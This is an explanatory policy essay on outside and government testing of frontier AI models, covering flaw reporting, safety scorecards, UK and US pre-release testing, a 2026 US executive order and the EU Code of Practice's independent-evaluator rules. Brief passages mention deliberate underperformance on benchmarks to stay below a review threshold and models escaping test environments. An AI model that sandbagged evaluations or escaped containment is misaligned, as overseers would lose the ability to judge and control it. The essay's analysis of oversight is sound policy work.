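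In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that any developer can adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits to waive conflicting terms to a limited extent, to refrain from legal action, and to make known that a researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues. The statement contains no explicit promise to keep the researcher's account open. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) named no frontier developer that had adopted it, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network, some of whom may work as little as five hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before they publish a vulnerability, so they can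 agree on timing.

### Somewhere to send the report

Some of the same researchers wrote about flaw reporting in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). A single jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but the person who finds it has to tell each company separately. Majumdar and colleagues suggest a coordination centre, like those for software security, that would pass reports to anyone subscribed to the relevant tag. Meta, for instance, might subscribe to the tag for its model Llama 3.3.

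*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present". It surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents, of which only three allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that the developers' reporting channels existed, and there was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

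Researchers built FLARE-AI, an alternative system for reporting problems with AI models, after consulting 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and can send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The team has not yet measured whether this leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form makes reporting easier, but the company that receives a report still decides whether to act on it.

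### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tries to influence companies through their reputations. Its AI Safety Index first appeared in November 2024 and now comes out twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

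External testing counts towards the grade for risk assessment, which also covers a company's own tests. For the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded who had tested each company's model, what the testers examined, how much access they had, whether they could publish freely and whether they finished before the company's staff began to use the model widely. OpenAI named nine outside groups that had tested GPT-5. Google and xAI reported outside testing without naming the testers, and the institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

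These are the overall grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with two of the six areas:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
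| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall, but OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", in the words of the Future of Life Institute.

Critics often object that such a scorecard rewards disclosure more than safety. As with the scores for the White House pledges, a company gets no credit for tests it keeps secret, while a rival could score well by publishing a polished account of weaker tests. The survey adds to the problem because outsiders cannot easily check a company's answers about testers it will not name.

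In another scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 and then let them respond. Scores rose by almost ten points on average, mostly because companies clarified or added to what they had disclosed. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher. Rewarding disclosure is appropriate in a transparency index, but it is a reason for caution when a safety index relies on similar evidence.

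The objection is only partly right about the AI Safety Index, because the reviewers also consider how models perform on safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no safety framework and rank below Meta overall, yet both score higher than Meta on current harms. Marking down secrecy is also reasonable, because a customer or regulator cannot rely on a test that nobody outside the company knows about. Still, the overall grade is a poor guide to which chatbot is safest to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in practice.

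It is unclear whether low grades change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 index after publishing a more detailed framework, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

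The transparency index gives a similar impression. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although new and stricter indicators may explain part of the fall. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14. All five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of a ranking but see little to gain from reaching the top. If so, a scorecard can set a minimum for companies that care about their reputation but will have trouble pushing them much further.

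### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Campaigners can also focus on a single company's broken promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its testing, including how governments and other outsiders took part. According to TIME, Google published a short document with a brief section on safety 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added detailed results that mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

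Volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, emailed their members of parliament about this. On 29 August the group published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and three more signed later. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each model which governments and independent groups had tested it, and when.

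The demand about deployment referred to an excuse Google had given in April, when Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the model had no safety report because its release was "experimental". Days earlier, Google had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

Google told TIME in reply that it was keeping its commitments and that outside groups, including UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested the model. It acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model only after its release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

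The parliamentarians had a strong case about late publication, because a report that arrives a month late is no use to people deciding whether to rely on a model in its first weeks. Their case about the testing itself was weaker, because the Seoul text calls for independent evaluators only "as appropriate", and Google had used some. The letter did get results. After it, Google addressed whether it had shared the model with governments, a question it had not answered when a journalist asked earlier. But its statement to TIME contained neither a timetable nor a new definition of deployment. The testers' names also came out in a reply to a magazine, and the Future of Life Institute's comparison of companies that winter still recorded that Google did not name them individually.

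Google was not the worst offender, since at the time of the letter xAI had published no safety report at all for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was close by, with DeepMind's headquarters in London. A letter from British politicians probably carried more weight with Google than it would have with xAI, since this kind of pressure works best on companies with something to lose locally.

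### Whose harms the tests look for

Other campaigners object to the focus of this effort. In October 2023, before the summit at Bletchley Park, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to complain that the summit concentrated on remote, catastrophic risks and left out the workers and communities already affected by AI. Their examples included people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or are unfairly profiled by postcode when they apply for a loan.

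American groups had made a related complaint about the White House pledges that July. The pledges mentioned bias and privacy, but EPIC, a privacy campaign group, pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement gave no way of holding companies to their promises. EPIC wanted Congress and regulators to make enforceable rules on fairness, privacy and civil rights.

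Some critics also doubt that red-teaming is the right tool. Researchers at Data & Society, an American research institute, argued in a 2023 policy brief that it is no "one-stop solution" to the harms of AI. A red team usually looks for bad answers, but many everyday harms do not show up in a single answer. If an employer uses a model to rank 10,000 job applicants and the model places older people slightly lower, each ranking may look reasonable on its own. Finding the pattern requires the employer's records and a statistical comparison. Prompting a model also does not reveal how much a company pays the people who label its training data.

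Whoever hires the red team can also decide what counts as a failure. Even the safe-harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues partly shares this problem, because it describes the research it would protect largely by what a company's own usage policy forbids. A company that never prohibited a certain kind of unfairness might not treat a report of it as a safety finding. The FLARE-AI team accepts reports of any flaw, but acknowledges that its categories rest on value judgements that others may dispute.

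People who put catastrophic risk first reply that tests before release matter most for harms that cannot be remedied afterwards. If a lending model proves biased after release, a regulator can order the lender to correct it and compensate the applicants, but no regulator could remedy an engineered pandemic in that way. They can also argue that discrimination and consumer law already apply to lenders and employers, whereas few laws cover what a model may teach someone about weapons.

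Another answer is that both camps need the same access. The DEF CON contestants looked for demographic bias as well as security flaws, and a safe harbour would protect someone who studies racist answers as much as someone who studies pathogens. The AI Safety Index has nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety. This argument is persuasive for legal rights and reporting channels, which are easy to share, but less so for money and attention, which are limited. The Gemini letter, for example, mentioned human extinction but not discrimination. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American group campaigning against biased AI, has called for independent audits that involve the communities an algorithm affects. Such audits would give those communities a say in what testers look for, which a safe harbour alone would not do.

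## Government testing before release

A government could require developers by law to let outsiders test their models, whereas campaign groups can only ask. It can also use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking in the tests. Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and neither body can stop a release.

### From agreement to report

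Suppose Tarn offers its Tarn 4 model to a government institute six weeks before the planned launch. They first agree on what Tarn will share, how the institute will protect it and who may publish what. Outsiders seldom see these terms. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the American government did not disclose the details of the new agreements it announced in May 2026. The government did give their general scope, which includes testing before and after release and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

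Tarn then gives the testers access to the model, usually through its own servers, so that the model never leaves the company. It provides the version it plans to sell and another with reduced safeguards, because the institute wants to know both what Tarn 4 can do and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in September 2025. It gave UK AISI variants of its models without some of the usual protections, along with internal policies and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. It also switched off particular safeguards so that the testers could examine the others separately.

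The tests depend on each institute's remit. The American centre, CAISI, concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. UK AISI also studies how well models can act on their own. In November 2024 the two bodies published the results of a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. A biologist might question Tarn 4 about a laboratory procedure while a colleague gives the model a practice network to break into.

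The testers can report serious findings as they arise, so that Tarn's engineers can fix a safeguard and send it back for retesting. Tarn receives a fuller report at the end. It decides which findings to act on and how much to disclose in the system card, though the institute may also publish its own account.

Tarn can then launch on the planned day, whatever the report contains. UK AISI has described itself since its founding as a testing body and not a regulator, and it does not certify models as safe. Tarn's own safety framework might still forbid the launch if the testers had shown that the model crossed a threshold, and a court might later ask why Tarn had ignored a written warning. But if Tarn's managers disagree with the testers, the managers decide whether to launch.

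### Britain after Bletchley

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing models before and after release. Sunak said companies should not mark their own homework, and turned an existing government taskforce into the institute now called UK AISI.

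The Bletchley agreement was a statement of intent that did not settle which models the institute would get, how long before release it would get them, or how many safeguards would be removed. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers were pressing the institute to explain what its tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if they found a problem. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to testing before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out, and Nick Clegg of Meta objected to having to meet separate requirements in every country.

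Some of this was probably reluctance, but there were also practical difficulties. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so giving an institute a month with the final version would delay the launch by about a month. A version with few safeguards is also one of the riskiest things a company could let outsiders use.

Access improved within months. Anthropic let the institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and testing before release later became routine for some developers, though it was never legally required. When Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in 2025, parliamentarians could therefore complain only that the company had broken a promise.

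### America's reporting duty and what replaced it

The American government began with a legal requirement. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government how they were protecting it and share the results of their red-teaming. The order mentioned tests for help with biological weapons, for hacking and for self-replication.

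The order required companies to report their test results, but it did not require them to run tests, and it did not give officials the right to test the model themselves. A developer that tested less thoroughly would therefore have had less to report. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

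Government testing continued because it rested on separate agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break from using national security as a pretext for regulation, but Tom's Hardware found that the core work had stayed largely the same.

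In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five. The Commerce Department said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That total includes both released and unreleased models, so it does not show how often CAISI tested a model early enough to influence its release. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil noted in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that details of the department's announcement later disappeared from its website.

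CAISI is also small for its workload. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One director lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models. By November it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Without published reports, outsiders would find it difficult to tell which was happening.

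### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

By May 2026 the White House was considering a larger role in testing. Many of the ideas under discussion had already appeared in the Biden order that Trump revoked, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). An early draft would have imposed 90 days of mandatory testing, as The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports. The version that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Section 3 of the text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four main elements:

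1. **Classified benchmarking.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. **A threshold.** The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults several other officials first.
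3. **Government access.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations that will get the model early, to help secure critical infrastructure.

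A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. If a power company or a bank can use the model a few weeks before everyone else, it may be able to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals can use the same model to look for them.

Accounts of the order differ on which release the 30 days precede. The Next Web and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describe them as preceding release to the public. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* describes them as preceding release to any organisation outside the government. The order refers to the period before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". If Tarn gave the government access on 1 March, it could therefore give Tarn 4 to a group of banks and utilities on 31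 March and to the public later. The order sets no interval between those two releases. It also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still meet its terms.

The order covers fewer dangers than CAISI's agreements do because its threshold is based on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not meet it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the developer. The order does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the standards institute to which CAISI belongs.

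| | Order 14110 (2023) | CAISI agreements (2024 and 2026) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Results of its own red-teaming | Access to new models | Access to models above a classified threshold |
| Legal force | Binding until January 2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Dangers covered | Several, including biological weapons, hacking and self-replication | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
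| Who examines the model | The developer, or testers it hires | CAISI | "The Federal Government" |

The Congressional Research Service says coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, who complained that companies can still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review".

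### How voluntary the reviews are

Nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises a licensing or approval requirement for AI models. This is narrower than the ban on compulsory licences that people often describe, because the section leaves in place the government's powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter under the export-control laws, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer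 Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the letter to an American company's warning that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a worldwide licence on these grounds. The department had long held that remote access to software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter. In response to the letter, Anthropic added a new filter, and it restored access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the department had relaxed the controls.

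Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were, in the company's words, "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this even of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department needed to take the models off the market. A published CAISI report might have cleared this up.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. It released the model more widely on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026),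 a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, saying that "No such permission is required or granted".

The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best models off the market. That gave it good reason to agree to a review and a slower launch, whatever the order allowed. This kind of pressure is unpredictable. A licensing law would specify which models need approval, what the tests have to show and how to appeal, but in June 2026 developers had to guess.

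Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress on 10 November that would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would give government testers the power to delay a release, which they currently lack.

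### The framework nobody may photograph

The June order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which covers the practical rules for government access. They finished on time, and on 4 August White House staff went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

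Even the companies at the meeting have had trouble using the framework. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that they could not scan or photograph the final version and were largely relying on memory. In September, people involved still did not know who would review the models or how to tell which models were covered. One of them said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know when they were making a frontier model.

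Companies that were not at the meeting are worse off. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. A small developer that has never seen the framework cannot plan a launch around it or find out what would make its customers eligible as trusted partners.

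The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to the classified benchmark. It argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without review, and one set too low would delay a developer by weeks for no benefit. The order is slightly less clear about who decides, because it lets the director choose the threshold but leaves the judgement on each model to "the Federal Government". The NSA will probably make that judgement too, since it knows the benchmark best.

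The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres work for government sponsors under long-term contracts and do not depend on AI developers for money. They have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners.

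This would be an improvement, because someone other than the NSA could notice that a test was badly built, but the assessors would still not be fully independent. The centres the federation has in mind work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be freer to disagree with OpenAI than with the NSA. Their findings would presumably remain classified, so the public would have to trust the centres as well as the NSA.

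The administration has made little public case for secrecy. An official told Axios only that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). There is a better case for secrecy, at least for the benchmark, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail just often enough to stay below the threshold. Realistic hacking tests might also draw on flaws and techniques that the NSA does not want foreign governments to learn. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government in testing.

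These reasons for secrecy apply only weakly to the framework. A university keeps its exam questions secret but still tells students when the exam is, who marks it and how to enter. Publishing the equivalent rules for AI models would not reveal anything about how to hack a power station. The order itself classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

### Which government goes first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. City AM covered the story the next morning in Koopman's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models, and that this had been the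 policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and said that only a set of American organisations had access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. De Zoete wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

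The American reasoning, like that of the June order, is that a country should repair its own systems before a powerful hacking tool spreads. Each additional recipient also adds a place from which a model could leak. But UK AISI tests models to find their weaknesses, and its findings can help the developer protect American users too. Making it wait could also leave it very little time to test. If the American agencies kept Tarn 4 to themselves for 30 days and Tarn planned to launch a week later, the British testers would get a week at most. The American side would be giving up a lot of help, since UK AISI has a far larger budget than CAISI.

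The two governments could instead test a model at the same time, as their institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. That joint test came later in 2024, after the governments agreed in April to work together on testing.

The dispute was public for less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) also reported the reversal, but the White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The reversal did not give UK AISI any right to the next model. In August it was still unclear whether an allied government can count as a "trusted partner", and the White House's unpublished framework may contain the answer.

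## The European Union's rule on independent evaluators

In Britain and the United States, developers can legally refuse government testing, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them for large-scale dangers. A Code of Practice under the Act calls for independent outsiders to do part of the testing. The Code is voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the Act itself.

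### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can fall into this class because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons.

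Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, its training data, how many people and businesses use it, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The full duties can therefore apply to a very capable model that took relatively little computation to train.

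The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

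### What Article 55 leaves open

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The article doesn't specify who has to do the testing. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. If the Act were the only rule, Tarn could argue that testing by its own engineers was enough.

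According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the AI Act by adhering to it, and should have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. However, a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, confirms that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company that follows the Code therefore has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law.

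### Appendix 3.5

The Code's safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Every signatory has to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model for these risks. These tests are part of the full assessment, so they have to take place before release.

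The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This probably allows a developer to pay its evaluators, since payment need not create dependence, but an evaluator that got most of its income from Tarn would have trouble qualifying to test Tarn 4.

Evaluators must also meet three conditions:

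- They have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- They have suitable measures for keeping information secure.
- They have agreed to protect commercial secrets, if they need access to them.

The developer has to give independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would take up most of the time that usually passes between finishing a model and launching it.

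The developer sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report. It attaches any reports from its evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators and whether their findings influenced its decision. The evaluators cannot veto a release. The developer has promised not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it sets the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets them.

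The regulator might not see the evaluators' reports until after the model's release. The Model Report is normally due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days later if it first sends a shorter interim version. That version must justify the release and describe any part the outside evaluators played in the decision, but it doesn't have to include their reports.

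Once a model is on sale, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with few safeguards. They may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can generally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. These terms resemble the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024, but each company writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, so researchers it rejects are not protected.

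### When a company can do without outsiders

Appendix 3.5 contains two exemptions. One applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The company must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify the exemption in its Model Report.

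The reason for this is practical. Few groups can test a frontier model for, say, help with nuclear weapons, and a company should not have to wait indefinitely for one to become free. But the appendix does not address why the search failed. If Tarn offered a low fee and demanded control over publication, good evaluators might refuse, and Tarn could report that it had found nobody. The AI Office would have to examine Tarn's terms to distinguish this from a real shortage.

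The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Suppose that six months after Tarn 4, Tarn wants to release Tarn 4.1, which is cheaper to run and writes better Portuguese. It would like to skip the outside evaluation. (Tarn could base its procedure on the model framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain, which has a section on this exemption.)

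Tarn must first show that Tarn 4 is a valid point of comparison, which the Code calls a safe reference model. To qualify, Tarn 4 must have gone through the full risk assessment, Tarn must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Tarn must also know enough about Tarn 4, which the Code assumes when a company developed the model itself, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A serious incident involving Tarn 4 in the meantime could therefore undermine the case for Tarn 4.1.

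Tarn next considers how someone could cause harm with the new model. If it foresees a materially different scenario, perhaps because Tarn 4.1 can operate a web browser and Tarn 4 could not, Tarn cannot use the exemption for that risk.

Benchmarks come in at this point. Tarn runs short, up-to-date benchmarks of general capabilities and of the capabilities relevant to each risk. The new model's scores must all be equal to or lower than the old one's, within a negligible margin of error. Tarn can disregard a minor improvement if it does not materially increase the risk. With invented scores and a margin of two points, the results might be:

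| Benchmark | Tarn 4 | Tarn 4.1 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 71% | 72% | Within the margin |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 61% | 60% | Exemption still possible |
| Hacking | 40% | 52% | Outside evaluation required for cyberattacks |

The comparison applies to each risk separately, so Tarn may not need outside biologists but still needs outside hackers. It may also need outsiders to test for loss of control, because a model that is better at hacking could be better at escaping its test environment.

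Besides showing equal scores, Tarn must know of no difference in the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If its engineers had loosened the biology filter because customers complained about refusals, Tarn 4.1 could fail this condition even with the same biology score as before. Tarn must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and set out the whole argument in its Model Report.

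The weakness of this procedure is that Tarn chooses the benchmarks, runs them and decides whether a difference matters, and so decides whether it needs independent evaluators. If both models score 98% on an easy test, the test cannot show that the new one is more dangerous. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out the worst choices, but only if the AI Office checks them. The public may be unable to check, because a company need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model.

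A series of small updates could also add up to a model far more capable than the one outsiders had tested, if Tarn compared 4.1 with 4, 4.2 with 4.1 and so on. The Code may prevent this, since a reference model must have completed the full assessment, and Tarn 4.1 skipped part of it. But Tarn could reply that a model that validly uses an exemption has completed the assessment, and the text is unclear on this. Models released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as reference models without having gone through its assessment, though after more than a year of progress, few new frontier models could match such old scores.

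### How the requirement survived the drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on successive drafts. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

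The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments specifically for developers of systemic-risk models. It kept the provision for outside assessment before release but exempted models that a company could show to be sufficiently safe.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained that the draft still contained "burdensome external risk assessments". Industry critics argued that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had already called the Code's requirements unworkable. In April the American government also urged the Commission to abandon the Code in its existing form, though it objected to more than outside testing.

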